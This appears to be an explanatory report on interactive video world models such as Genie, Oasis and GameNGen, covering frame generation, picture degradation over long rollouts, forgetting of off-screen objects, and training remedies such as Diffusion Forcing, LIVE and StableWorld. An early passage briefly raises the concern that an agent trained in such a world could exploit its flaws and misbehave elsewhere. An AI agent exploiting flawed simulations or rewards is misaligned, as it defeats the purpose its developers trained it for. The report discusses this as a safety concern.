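# Long-rollout drift and inconsistency in interactive video world models

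## What is an interactive video world model, and how does it make a world?

An interactive video world model is a neural network that generates the next frames of an environment from earlier frames and the latest action of a user or an agent. To the user it looks much like a video game, with a key to move the view forward and a mouse to turn it. But the network, trained on large collections of video, generates the environment frame by frame rather than displaying one that a programmer built. Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known example, and the company presents it as both a creative tool and a training ground for AI agents.

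A rollout is one continuous run of such a model. Over a long rollout, the picture tends to lose quality, objects change or disappear while off screen, and things happen that no action caused. An agent trained in such a world might learn to depend on these flaws and might then behave badly in the environment it was meant for, so the flaws are a concern for AI safety as well as for game design.

Oasis, an imitation of the block-building game Minecraft that the companies Decart and Etched released in late 2024, shows one of the flaws clearly. If a player stands in front of a house, tilts the view up until the sky fills the screen, and lowers it again, the landscape is different, and any house in it is a different house. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, reported that looking straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground produced a new world every time. In Minecraft, the house would still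 be there. The difference comes from how the two programs make their pictures.

### One step of the loop

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey of the field, write a single step as

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, in practice the next frame. The action $a_t$ is what the user or agent has just done, and $c_t$ is any further instruction, such as a text prompt asking for rain. The history $H_t$ contains all the frames so far, along with the earlier actions and instructions, and $\phi$ denotes the network's weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the next frame from a probability distribution, so the same history and the same key press can lead to different frames. Each new frame becomes part of $H_{t+1}$, and all later frames depend on it. Researchers call this process of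 feeding outputs back in as inputs autoregression. Language models write text in the same way, a word or part of a word at a time.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to follow one step from beginning to end. A Genie 2 rollout starts from a single image, which in the published examples comes from Imagen 3, a text-to-image model. An autoencoder then compresses the image. Its encoder network reduces a frame to a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and its decoder network rebuilds the frame from them. A frame at 720p, the resolution of the later Genie 3, holds about 2.8 million color values, many of them nearly the same as their neighbors, so predicting latents takes far less computation than predicting pixels.

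When the player presses a key, the program also encodes the key press as numbers and passes them to the dynamics model with the latents of past frames. The dynamics model is a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which every part of the output can draw on any part of the input. The Genie 2 team trained its transformer with a causal mask, which stops a frame from drawing on later frames. The transformer produces the latents of the next frame, and the decoder turns them into a picture for the player. The program then adds these latents to those of the past frames and waits for the next key press.

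Genie 2 makes the new latents by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to the latents of a real frame and train the network to remove it. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise on each pass until clean latents remain. Every pass also takes the past frames and the action as inputs, so the resulting frame fits them. All of these passes happen within a single time step of the video.

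There is a complication with the action. The past frames alone already fix most of what the next frame should look like, so a key press can end up with too little influence. Genie 2 uses a technique called classifier-free guidance to strengthen it. In the standard form of the technique, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the action as an input and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

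$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}), \quad w > 1$$

Repeated passes take time, and a playable world running at 24 frames per second needs a new frame about every 42 milliseconds. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues made their published Genie 2 samples with the full model. To play it in real time, they had to use a distilled version (a faster network trained to imitate a slower one), which had lower picture quality.

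Diffusion is the most common method, but Liu and colleagues list MineWorld, another Minecraft model, as a purely autoregressive transformer, a design closer to that of a language model. Systems also differ in how much they generate at a time. Some produce one frame per step, and others produce a chunk, a short run of consecutive frames. A chunk of twelve frames at 24 frames per second would cover half a second. Long chunks make motion smooth within the chunk, but if the player presses a key partway through, it has no effect until the next chunk begins. Ordinary video generators produce all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can draw on late ones. An interactive model cannot do this, because the late frames depend on actions the player has not yet chosen. According to Liu and colleagues, developers turn a video generator into an interactive world model by making it causal and giving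 it actions as an input.

In the formula, the history $H_t$ reaches back to the first frame, but real systems often use less. The context window is the set of past frames that the model can use to generate the next one, and every frame in it adds computation to that step. One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that if a user returns to a place after a minute, the model needs the relevant information from a minute ago, and the computation has to run several times a second while the past keeps growing. A frame that has dropped out of the window can affect the next one only through its effect on the frames that remain.

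### The contrast with a game engine

A conventional video game runs on a game engine, which stores the world as a set of variables, such as a house's coordinates, the player's health and inventory, and whether a door is open. On every tick, the engine updates these variables according to its rules, then draws whatever part of the world the camera faces. When the player looks at the sky, the engine stops drawing the house but keeps its coordinates stored. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads Genie's development, says in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that Genie simulates everything end to end, "with no game engine running in the background".

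*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) provides notation for the difference between a game engine and an interactive video world model. A world has a state $w_t$, which covers its objects, their properties and their relations. Given an action $a_t$, the state changes by the rule $w_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid w_t, a_t)$. A camera in position $\pi_t$ then yields a frame, $x_t \sim \mathcal{O}(\cdot \mid w_t, \pi_t)$. The frame is a partial and lossy record of the state, since it leaves out whatever is behind the camera or inside a closed box. A game engine computes $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ separately and stores $w_t$ between ticks. An interactive video world model usually generates new frames directly from old ones and stores the frames, so the recent frames serve as its state.

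Most of the failures that later sections describe follow from this. If nothing in the context window shows the house, the model has no information about which house to draw, so it draws a likely one. This probably happens in Oasis when a player looks at the sky and the recent frames fill with sky. The same applies to quantities that a game engine would store as numbers. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, GameNGen, a Google model that imitates the shooting game *Doom*, loses track within seconds of where out-of-sight enemies are and how much ammunition is left.

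A rollout can go wrong in this way and still look smooth. Wu and colleagues distinguish coherence between neighboring frames from consistency of the underlying world. Coherence only requires each frame to differ little from the last, while consistency requires that a single world obeying its own rules could have produced the whole sequence. The tilt up to the sky and down to a different house can be coherent at every frame, but it is not consistent. A training method that rewards plausible next frames directly encourages coherence, but it encourages consistency only to the extent that the available frames reveal the underlying world.

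A network may compute something like the position of a wall from the frames it has. Wu and colleagues give this inferred state its own symbol and warn that it generally differs from the true state. Other systems store geometry. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, two methods that represent a scene explicitly in three dimensions and let a camera move around in it consistently. They say that Genie 3 has no such representation, that its consistency emerged from training, and that its worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because they are made frame by frame. Storing a house's geometry keeps the house consistent, but somebody has to specify how it burns, floods or collapses, whereas a video model can learn all of that from footage.

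### From GameNGen to Genie 4

The idea is older than these systems. In the interview with Google, Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model" among developers. The oldest game model in Liu and colleagues' overview is GameGAN, from 2020. It used generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Several diffusion models of game worlds followed, including GameNGen, which simulated *Doom*. Oasis put a generated Minecraft into the browser shortly before DIAMOND appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

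Google DeepMind designed the Genie models to generate worlds of any kind. It showed Genie 1 in February 2024 and Genie 2 in December 2024, but released neither to the public (Starling Lab, 2026). Ordinary video doesn't come with a record of which buttons anyone pressed, so Genie 1's developers trained an additional network to infer, from the video alone, the actions that would account for the changes between frames. Genie 1 made two-dimensional worlds, and Genie 2 made three-dimensional ones. Genie 2's worlds lasted up to a minute, though most of the published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds.

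Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on August 5, 2025. It was the first Genie model to run in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p, and it let users type in events, such as a change of weather, while the world was running. The public could first try it on January 29, 2026, when Google opened a prototype to US subscribers of its most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

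Google DeepMind presented Genie 4 to a small group of testers on October 27, 2026, and Google opened it to subscribers on November 18 (*Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound, speaking characters and more realistic physics. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behavior, and reasoning by other Gemini models helps keep it coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* compares the language model to a film director who plans the steps of a scene and checks the frames. In an experiment with robots, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. In Liu and colleagues' notation, those captions are part of $c_t$. They record some of what should happen next outside the frames, but a caption such as "pick up the red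 piece" does not record where every other piece is.

Genie 3 allows longer sessions than the newer Genie 4. Google recommends Genie 3 for long runs, and raised its limit from 60 seconds to three minutes on the day it made Genie 4 available. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that Genie 4 can be used continuously for about one minute.

There are also open models, such as Matrix-Game 3.0 and LingBot-World, whose weights researchers can download. Liu and colleagues count the Matrix-Game series among the successful attempts at a generated game engine, and LingBot-World among the generalists. The open models are more important for studying long rollouts than their fame suggests, because outsiders can run them for as long as the hardware allows, feed in the same actions many times, and inspect the latents as well as the frames.

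### Why developers want agents to train in generated worlds

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. The environment responds with a new observation, and the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The return is the total reward over an episode, that is, over one attempt from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is

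$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy so that the return it can expect goes up.

Training general agents that act in a space takes a great many attempts, and Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues identify the shortage of rich and varied environments as the traditional bottleneck. Building games by hand is slow, and practice in the real world, as Parker-Holder told Google, would be dangerous and costly. A model that turns any image or sentence into a playable place would remove the shortage. Unlike in reality, the developer can restart from the same frame, have the agent act differently each time, and compare the outcomes. The developer can also add rare mishaps on demand by typing them in. Car makers have a similar interest. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reports that Rivian bought the company Third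 Dimension to bring simulation for self-driving tests in-house.

Google DeepMind has tested SIMA, an agent that follows everyday-language instructions in 3D games, in worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3. In one test, Genie 2 generated a forest with two houses, and SIMA had to open either the red door or the blue one, as instructed. These tests demonstrated an existing agent acting in a generated world. Training an agent in a generated world and then using it elsewhere is a harder test, and the evidence on it appears later in this report.

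The generated world supplies the agent's observations, but not necessarily its reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 receives the agent's actions but no information about its goal. In a game engine, a developer could check the variable that records whether a door is open. A world that consists of frames may have no such variable, so success has to be judged from the picture. Liu and colleagues speak of rewards "extracted from generated videos". Genie 4 already has a component that works in a similar way. According to Mynavi News, Gemini 3.8 Flash splits a goal into steps and checks the generated video to decide whether each step has succeeded. An error in the picture can therefore affect both what the agent observes and the reward it gets.

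### Three kinds of failure

Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 concedes that visual details and object permanence can drift. Object permanence is the property that a thing goes on existing, with its state intact, while it is out of view, and drift is the gradual departure of a rollout from its starting appearance, layout or rules. The problem becomes more noticeable, the page adds, in longer simulations, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around the scene. At least three different failures lie behind such reports:

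- Degradation is the loss of picture quality over a rollout, as small errors in the generated frames feed into the frames that come after them.
- Forgetting is the change or disappearance of things that have left the screen, like the house in Oasis.
- Uncaused change, or hallucinated state change, is an event that neither the actions nor the world's rules account for, such as the ghost that appears in a Genie 2 garden while the player does nothing at all.

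## Why does the picture degrade the longer a rollout runs?

The usual explanation is a mismatch between how developers train an interactive video world model and how they run it. During training, the network receives a stretch of past frames from a recorded video and generates the next one, which the training program scores against the real next frame. The past frames always come from the recording, so the network's errors never carry over into its next input. Researchers call this method teacher forcing.

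A model is trained on real past frames, but during a rollout it has to work from the frames it has just generated. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

Suppose a player stands in front of a gray wall and presses nothing. The first generated frame makes the wall imperceptibly too bright, and the model then uses that frame as part of the history for generating the second. The training videos contained few walls that brighten for no reason, so the network has had little training in correcting this error. It may copy the brighter wall and add another small error. After dozens of frames, the history no longer resembles anything in the training data, and the network's output can be almost anything.

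Language models are also trained by teacher forcing, yet they can write for pages without degrading into noise. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) describes the instability as a problem with continuous data such as video, as opposed to text. A language model picks each word from a fixed list. If its probabilities are slightly off, it usually picks the same word anyway, and the word fed back as input carries no numerical error. The latents of a video frame are real numbers, so a slight error in them stays in the history.

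### What the degradation looks like

*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes textures smearing and geometry warping until the scene no longer looks like any plausible world. Edges blur, and colors shift, often becoming garishly saturated. Grass or brickwork may turn into a repeating pattern. Some rollouts decline slowly and then collapse within seconds into a nearly frozen picture that no longer responds to the controls.

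The picture can degrade quickly. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GameNGen, the *Doom* imitation mentioned earlier, and showed a 50-frame rollout from a version with no protection against drift. The player does not move, and quality drops sharply after 20 to 30 frames, or 1 to 1.5 seconds at GameNGen's 20 frames per second.

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *StableWorld* that models collapse particularly in static or slowly changing scenes, even though little new has to be drawn. They held the view still in two downloadable models, Matrix-Game 2.0 and Open-Oasis, and measured how much frames differed when they were 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps apart. Neighboring frames were almost identical, but frames 20 steps apart were clearly different. If the picture had been flickering around a fixed state, the difference would have been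 about the same at every interval, so the errors must have been adding up. The latents showed the same pattern, so the decoder was not the source.

A stationary camera is probably hard to handle because the model copies the same content again and again, while a moving camera keeps replacing part of it. Moving the camera does not remove all the existing drift, though. Yang and colleagues show a rollout in which drift carries over from one view to the next until the whole scene collapses.

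### How a small error grows

A simple recursion captures the main possibilities. Let $e(t)$ be the error of frame $t$, meaning its distance from the nearest picture that the real environment could have produced. Then

$$e(t+1) = L\,e(t) + c$$

where $c$ is the new error that the model adds at each step, and $L$ is the factor by which it carries on the old error. If the rollout starts from a perfect frame, the error after $T$ steps is

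$$e(T) = c\,\frac{1-L^T}{1-L} \quad (L \neq 1), \qquad e(T) = cT \quad (L = 1)$$

A 10-second rollout at 24 frames per second has 240 steps. If $c = 0.001$ and $L = 0.99$, the model removes one percent of the old error at each step, and the total error comes to about 0.09. If $L = 1$, it is 0.24. If $L = 1.01$, it is 0.99, about eleven times the first total, although the model adds the same new error at each step. After a full minute, or 1,440 steps, the first rollout has leveled off at 0.10 and the second has reached 1.44. For the third, the formula gives about 170,000, which is no longer a meaningful measure because the picture would have collapsed long before.

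The numbers in this illustration are invented. In a real model, $L$ would differ between scenes and kinds of error, and $c$ would grow as the history became less familiar. But the recursion shows why teacher forcing does little to prevent drift. Teacher forcing always starts from $e = 0$, so it trains the network to make $c$ small but not to make $L$ small. When $L$ is 1.01, halving $c$ postpones any given level of error by at most 70 frames, or about three seconds. When $L$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $c/(1-L)$, however long the rollout runs. Training against drift aims to push $L$ below 1 by teaching the network to produce a good frame from a bad history.

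### Practice with noisy frames

The simplest way to train a model on flawed past frames is to corrupt clean ones. Valevski and colleagues did this with GameNGen, which they trained on recordings of an automatic agent playing *Doom*, by adding random noise to the latents of the past frames. They chose the noise strength at random, up to a maximum of 0.7, and gave it to the network as an extra input, sorted into ten bands. The network still had to produce the clean next frame, so it had to learn to correct errors in the past frames instead of copying them.

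With this change, the rollout of the motionless player showed no loss of quality over the same 50 frames. The developers can choose how much noise to add to the past frames at run time, and they found that the training helped a great deal even when they added none.

Valevski and colleagues also asked ten raters to watch short clips of GameNGen and the real game side by side and say which was real. The raters were right 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. In 150 further comparisons, using three-second clips taken 5 to 10 minutes into a session, they did no better than chance. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so this result is compatible with no decline in quality but does not show an improvement. A three-second clip also can't reveal that a corridor has changed since the player last walked through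 it. The researchers, who knew the simulation's weak points, could often pick out the real game after a few seconds. Still, a rollout that had previously broken down within two seconds was now passable after five minutes. The model simulated only one game and was trained on 70 million examples of it.

Diffusion Forcing, which Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues had published a month before GameNGen, is a more general version of the idea. It gives every frame in a training sequence its own independently drawn noise level. Diffusion Forcing treats noise as a partial mask, so a frame without noise is fully visible, a frame of pure noise is fully hidden, and every level between the two hides some of the detail. Teacher forcing trains the network only on a clean past followed by a hidden future, while ordinary video diffusion trains it only on frames that are all equally noisy. A network trained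 on every combination of noise levels can treat a history of generated frames as slightly noisy and rely more on their broad content than on their fine detail, where small errors would mostly lie.

Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues report that their model generated stable video past the length of its training sequences, where the methods they compared it with diverged. They also prove that, under certain conditions, their training raises a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to real sequences at all noise levels. Since the theorem concerns real sequences with noise added, it doesn't limit how far a rollout can drift.

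Random noise is an imperfect stand-in for a model's own mistakes because it alters each point in a frame independently, while a model's error may tint a whole wall or bend a door frame. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *LIVE* and support it with a controlled comparison. They trained models with the same architecture using teacher forcing, Diffusion Forcing and their own method, LIVE, then had each one continue real videos while following the same camera movements. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), which compare each generated frame with the real one pixel by pixel. Higher is better, and a 10-decibel drop means the average squared error has grown tenfold.

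| Training method | Home tours, up to 64 frames | Home tours, 256 frames or more | Game-engine videos, up to 64 frames | Game-engine videos, 400 frames or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 16.87 | 10.58 | 17.16 | 11.80 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 16.59 | 11.51 | 17.15 | 11.02 |
| LIVE | 18.11 | 13.89 | 17.83 | 12.96 |

On the home tours, Diffusion Forcing did slightly worse than teacher forcing at first and better later, as expected of a method that gives up some precision for robustness. On the game-engine videos, it was no better early on and worse over the long run, although it scored better on structural similarity in the same test. Noise evidently helps less reliably than one would expect from GameNGen's success, perhaps because *Doom*, with its narrow range of scenes, was an unusually favorable case.

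### Practice with the model's own mistakes

A more direct remedy is to have the model generate rollouts during training and compute the loss on them. However, comparing a rollout with the recording frame by frame would penalize the model for plausible futures that differ from the recorded one. For example, if the model starts from a real frame of a street and generates ten seconds of video, a car that turned right in the recording may turn left in the rollout. The longer the rollout, the less it resembles the recording.

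Self Forcing (Huang et al., 2025) trains a video model, the student, on whole rollouts generated from its own output. Instead of comparing each rollout with a particular recording, training moves the distribution of the student's rollouts toward the distribution of videos that a second, already trained model, the teacher, would produce. Because the training rollouts include the student's own mistakes, exposure bias disappears, at least for rollouts no longer than those it trained on.

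Huang and colleagues object that a suitable teacher takes a lot of compute to train, that the student cannot easily surpass it, and that the student may produce less varied videos. Their main objection is that the student is trained only on errors that build up within its training rollouts, so in longer rollouts it may again receive unfamiliar input and collapse. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it because they left out methods that rely on an interactive teacher. They did not have enough compute to train a large one.

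*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) concludes that the mismatch between training and use is not the only cause of degradation, citing earlier work in which color shift and blurring appeared even without it. The recursion helps explain why. Training on generated frames can lower $L$, but any network of limited size will still add some new error $c$ at each step, even in a short rollout.

Strong guidance and long stretches of past frames can also degrade the picture. Valevski and colleagues used classifier-free guidance to make GameNGen follow its past frames more closely. They kept the strength low, at 1.5, because stronger guidance introduced flaws into single frames, which the rollout then magnified. When Gao and colleagues trained their model by teacher forcing, they found that the longer the stretch of past frames, the more the network relied on it alone instead of predicting what came next, and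 picture quality suffered.

LIVE is an attempt to train a model on its own rollouts without a teacher. Suppose the window begins with a few real frames of a living room, and the model generates the remaining frames as the camera pans right. The training program then reverses both the order of the generated frames and the camera movement, and has the model regenerate the opening frames from these flawed ones. Whatever the model invented on the right-hand side of the room, the reversed pan ends at a view that was recorded, so the program can score the result frame by frame against the real footage.

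Quality declines over the forward pass, so after the reversal the cleanest generated frame is the one next to the target, and the network could copy from it and ignore the damaged ones. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues add a random amount of noise to each generated frame. Without the noise, PSNR for home tours of up to 200 frames fell from 14.57 to 13.83. They also raise the difficulty gradually, starting with windows of only real frames and replacing more and more of them with generated ones. When they started at the hardest setting, with a single real frame, PSNR was 13.58.

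Huang and colleagues started LIVE from a model that had already finished training with Diffusion Forcing, and trained it for another 20,000 steps. When they continued with Diffusion Forcing instead, the scores stopped improving, so LIVE's gains do not come from extra training alone. However, the method depends on being able to undo an action. A camera pan is easy to reverse, but it is less clear what a model would learn about explosions from a reversed one. LIVE also outperformed the other two training methods on recorded Minecraft play, but most of the evidence comes from camera movement.

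Gao and colleagues trained LingBot-World-Infinity, the second version of the open LingBot-World, on the model's own output at a larger scale. They started with teacher forcing and, to counter the overreliance on past frames, mixed in a second task in which the network generates a whole clip at once, as an ordinary video generator does. They then trained a faster student network to produce frames in a few passes. In the last stage, the student generated long rollouts, and two other networks estimated how its frames would have to change to become more likely as real video and less typical of the student's own output. The student was then trained to change its frames in that direction. This method is close to Self Forcing. They credit their anti-drift training for a picture that stays sharp long after those of earlier models have decayed.

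### Keeping clean frames in the window

All of these methods change the network's weights. StableWorld, by Yang and colleagues, instead changes only which past frames the network receives.

By default, Matrix-Game 2.0 has a context window of nine latent frames. When Yang and colleagues enlarged it to 36 and then to 90, the picture drifted more slowly, but generation took longer. They suspected that the benefit came from a few early frames, made before much error had built up, so they went back to a window of nine and kept the first three frames in it permanently. Drift almost stopped, but with the old frames always in the window, the model failed to move on to a new scene when the player's actions called for one.

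StableWorld is a compromise between these two settings. An ordinary window drops its oldest frames when new ones arrive. StableWorld keeps the newest frames so that motion stays smooth, and uses the oldest frame in the window as a clean reference. It compares each frame in between with this reference by matching distinctive points and checking whether a change of viewpoint could explain how they moved. If a frame shows much the same view as the reference, it is redundant and has probably drifted further, so StableWorld discards it. Once the player has moved on and the views no longer match, StableWorld drops the reference itself.

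Yang and colleagues tested StableWorld on 96 one-minute videos from Matrix-Game 2.0. The image quality score on VBench-Long, a standard set of automatic measures for long videos, rose from 63.39 to 73.52 out of 100, and generation took only about 1% longer. The score also rose from 67.72 to 74.67 on Open-Oasis and from 57.91 to 65.91 on 45-second videos from Hunyuan-GameCraft. In a study with 20 participants, StableWorld received between 77% and 96% of the votes for video quality, depending on the model.

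Several measures of steadiness hardly changed with StableWorld. Open-Oasis scored 99.24 for absence of flicker even without it. Yang and colleagues explain that a collapsed rollout is nearly static, and a static picture doesn't flicker. Rankings that reward steadiness can therefore place a model that has broken down too high. The amount of motion better distinguishes a stable rollout from a collapsed one, and in Open-Oasis it more than doubled with StableWorld.

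StableWorld shortens the chain of frames through which error accumulates. A frame that draws on a clean reference inherits little error, even if it is the thousandth in the rollout. But a reference helps only within the scene it shows. When the player walks into a new valley, the valley's first frames become the new reference, and they were generated from frames that had already drifted a little. Error would then build up with each change of scene instead of with each frame, which is much slower but still has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues' one-minute videos are too short to tell whether this matters in practice.

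### Can the error be removed?

Researchers' claims about this degradation seem to contradict each other. In the abstract of *Learning World Models for Interactive Video Generation*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call compounding error "inherently irreducible in autoregressive video generation". Huang and colleagues claim that LIVE keeps this error bounded, and Gao and colleagues call their world "drift-free".

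The first claim is weaker in the body of the paper, where Chen, Hu and colleagues write only, without proof, that compounding error may be inherent in current autoregressive methods. Their own method, VRAG, reduces the error by their measure. It gives the model earlier frames from similar positions, along with the player's coordinates and heading. They tested it on 20 Minecraft videos of 1,200 frames, about a minute of play each, and scored every frame by its structural similarity to the real one, with 1 meaning identical. VRAG averaged 0.349, and a plain model trained with Diffusion Forcing averaged 0.321. So "irreducible" can only mean that the error will not fall to zero. This is very likely true, since no network predicts every frame perfectly and $c$ is therefore never zero. But if $L$ is below 1, the error still levels off at $c/(1-L)$.

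The small gap between 0.349 and 0.321 doesn't show how much cleaner VRAG's pictures are. A score that compares a rollout with a recording falls both when the picture gets worse and when the rollout takes a different course. Valevski and colleagues found that GameNGen and the real game often diverged within a few frames, mostly because the player moved at a slightly different speed, though the pictures remained similar in quality. VRAG's coordinates would help it stay on the recorded course, which could raise its score even if its pictures were no cleaner. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that in one of their rollouts, frame 270 looks far better than frame 1,080, yet structural similarity and two other common measures give the two frames similar scores. They also trained a small network to tell generated frames from real ones, and its score tracked the visible decay much better. They left it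 out of their main results because it could misclassify output from methods it had not been trained on.

Huang and colleagues measured LIVE's picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures without requiring them to match frame by frame. Lower is better. On the home tours, LIVE's FID stayed near 10 at 32, 64, 128 and 200 frames, while the other methods got much worse beyond 64. But its PSNR fell from 18.11 to 13.89, so the squared error grew about 2.6 times. LIVE's pictures still looked like rooms after 200 frames, but they looked less and less like the rooms in the recording. Some of that divergence is legitimate, because the model has to invent the parts of the home it hasn't been shown.

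Huang and colleagues claim a bound on picture quality based on observation; they don't derive a limit that a rollout could not exceed. They argue that a model can return to the real frames only if it hasn't drifted too far from them, so training encourages it to stay close but doesn't guarantee that it will. The FID curve stays flat for 200 frames, or about eight seconds at 24 frames per second. That is more than six times the model's 32-frame window, so picture quality holds up well beyond the length used in training, but this is little evidence about an hour-long rollout.

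Gao and colleagues ran their model for an hour in a single session that passes through 20 scenarios. They report no visible decay and conclude that the stability is structural. No other test of these methods is nearly as long, and a model with $L$ above 1 for picture quality would be very unlikely to stay stable for an hour. But the evidence is thin, because they ran only one session and judged it by eye from sampled frames, without measuring drift. The scenarios averaged three minutes each, and Yang and colleagues found that errors build up mainly within one scene, so an hour in a single room might have been a harder test. The system also sharpens the decoded frames and adds frames between them for smoothness. If the session included this step, it could have hidden a slight blur in the model's own output.

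"Drift-free" also has a narrow meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that over very long rollouts, particular characters can subtly change in appearance and the art style may gradually shift. Both are drift in the ordinary sense. They also say the model does not remember places that have left its context window, but that is a separate failure with a different cause.

The training objective probably explains why a model can stay sharp for an hour but lose its style. Blurred or oversaturated frames are rare in real video, so a method that pulls rollouts toward real video corrects them. A slightly rounder face or slightly flatter shading is as common in real video as the original. Once the earlier frames have left the window, the model has no reference for correcting such a change. In the recursion, $L$ would then be below 1 for sharpness and about 1 for style. If each step moved the style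 by 0.001 in a random direction and nothing pulled it back, the typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. At 24 frames per second, it would be about 0.015 after ten seconds, too little to notice, and 0.29 after an hour. Nobody has measured this in LingBot-World-Infinity, but it would fit the slow changes that Gao and colleagues describe.

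## Why do things change or vanish once they leave the screen?

LingBot-World-Infinity kept its picture sharp for an hour, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that when the camera returns to a region that has left the context window, the model tends to generate the region again instead of recalling it. They call the result "persistent in appearance but not in identity".

A sharp, stable picture is therefore not evidence that a model has memory. *RELIC* (Hong, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares eight interactive models, including its own, and rates The Matrix and Yan as having no memory, although both can run indefinitely. Training against drift does not help a model remember a house that has left the screen, because a new house in its place is just as realistic.

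A model whose only record is its recent frames has to invent whatever those frames do not show. Suppose two rollouts are identical except that one has a red house and the other a white one. In both, the player looks at the sky until every frame in the context window shows the same sky. The model now receives the same input in both rollouts, so when the player looks down, the model draws a red house with the same probability $p$ in each. The chance of drawing the correct house is $p$ in the first rollout and at most $1-p$ in the second, so the average is at most one half. With a thousand equally likely houses, the average is at most one in a thousand. Better training can make the invented house more plausible, but it cannot raise these limits, because the input does not show which house was there.

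### Why the window is short

One remedy is to keep every frame in the window, but this takes many tokens, the small blocks of latents that a transformer processes as units. In RELIC, a 20-second clip of 317 frames comes to about 120,000 tokens, or roughly 380 per frame. At that rate, the 1,440 frames of a one-minute rollout would take about 550,000 tokens. RELIC's frames are only 480 by 832 pixels, and at 720p the same minute would take nearly 1.3 million.

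For each past token, the network stores a key and a value in a KV cache (short for key-value). Each new token has a query, which the network compares with every key, and it draws content mainly from the values whose keys match best. This operation is called attention. If each frame has $n$ tokens, generating frame $t$ takes about $n^2 t$ comparisons, and a rollout of $T$ frames takes about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} n^2 t \approx \frac{n^2 T^2}{2}$$

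in every layer of the network and on every denoising pass. With $n = 380$, frame 24 needs 3.5 million comparisons and frame 1,440 needs 208 million, but the model still has only 42 milliseconds for each. Extending a rollout from one minute to two quadruples the total.

In *MemCam*, Gao, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on their own video model. The model took 4.45 seconds to generate each new frame with 19 past frames as context, and 22.15 seconds with 76.

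Developers of real-time systems therefore shorten the window. Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, ran Matrix-Game 2.0 with a window of six latent frames. Each latent frame covers about four frames of video, so the model had access to roughly the last second of play. To improve consistency without a longer window, developers have to choose more carefully what goes into it.

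### Finding old frames by camera position

*WORLDMEM* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives a world model a bank of past frames, each stored with the time and the camera's pose, meaning its position and direction. When the player turns back toward the house, WorldMem looks for old frames whose field of view overlaps with the new one, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls geometric retrieval. The network then compares the poses to work out which details of those frames belong in the new picture. A demonstration on the project page shows the camera turning through 360 degrees and returning to its starting view with the details intact.

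MemCam works in a similar way, and its tests put numbers on the benefit. To estimate how far two views overlap, the program samples 10,000 points in space and counts how many lie in both views and how many in at least one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{points in both views}}{\text{points in either view}}$$

For each new frame, it picks the old frame with the greatest overlap and compresses it to a quarter of its usual number of tokens. In one test, the camera turned 90 degrees to the right and back, over 153 frames. In a harder one, it made a full turn clockwise and a full turn back, over 609 frames. The camera passed every direction twice, so Gao, Guan and colleagues could play the return in reverse and compare it with the way out. They also tried other ways of choosing the past frames. The scores are PSNR, in decibels:

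| Past frames given to the model | 90° and back | 360° and back |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 17.80 | 10.26 |
| Random | 17.36 | 12.13 |
| Greatest overlap | 17.83 | 14.81 |

On the short turn, the most recent frames still show the right part of the room, so choosing frames by overlap hardly helps. On the full turn, the most recent frames are the worst choice, and even random frames do better because some happen to show the right wall. This is good evidence that the model forgets because it lacks the relevant frames, not because it cannot use them. The recall is still rough. A PSNR of 14.81 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full brightness range, compared with 31% for the most recent frames.

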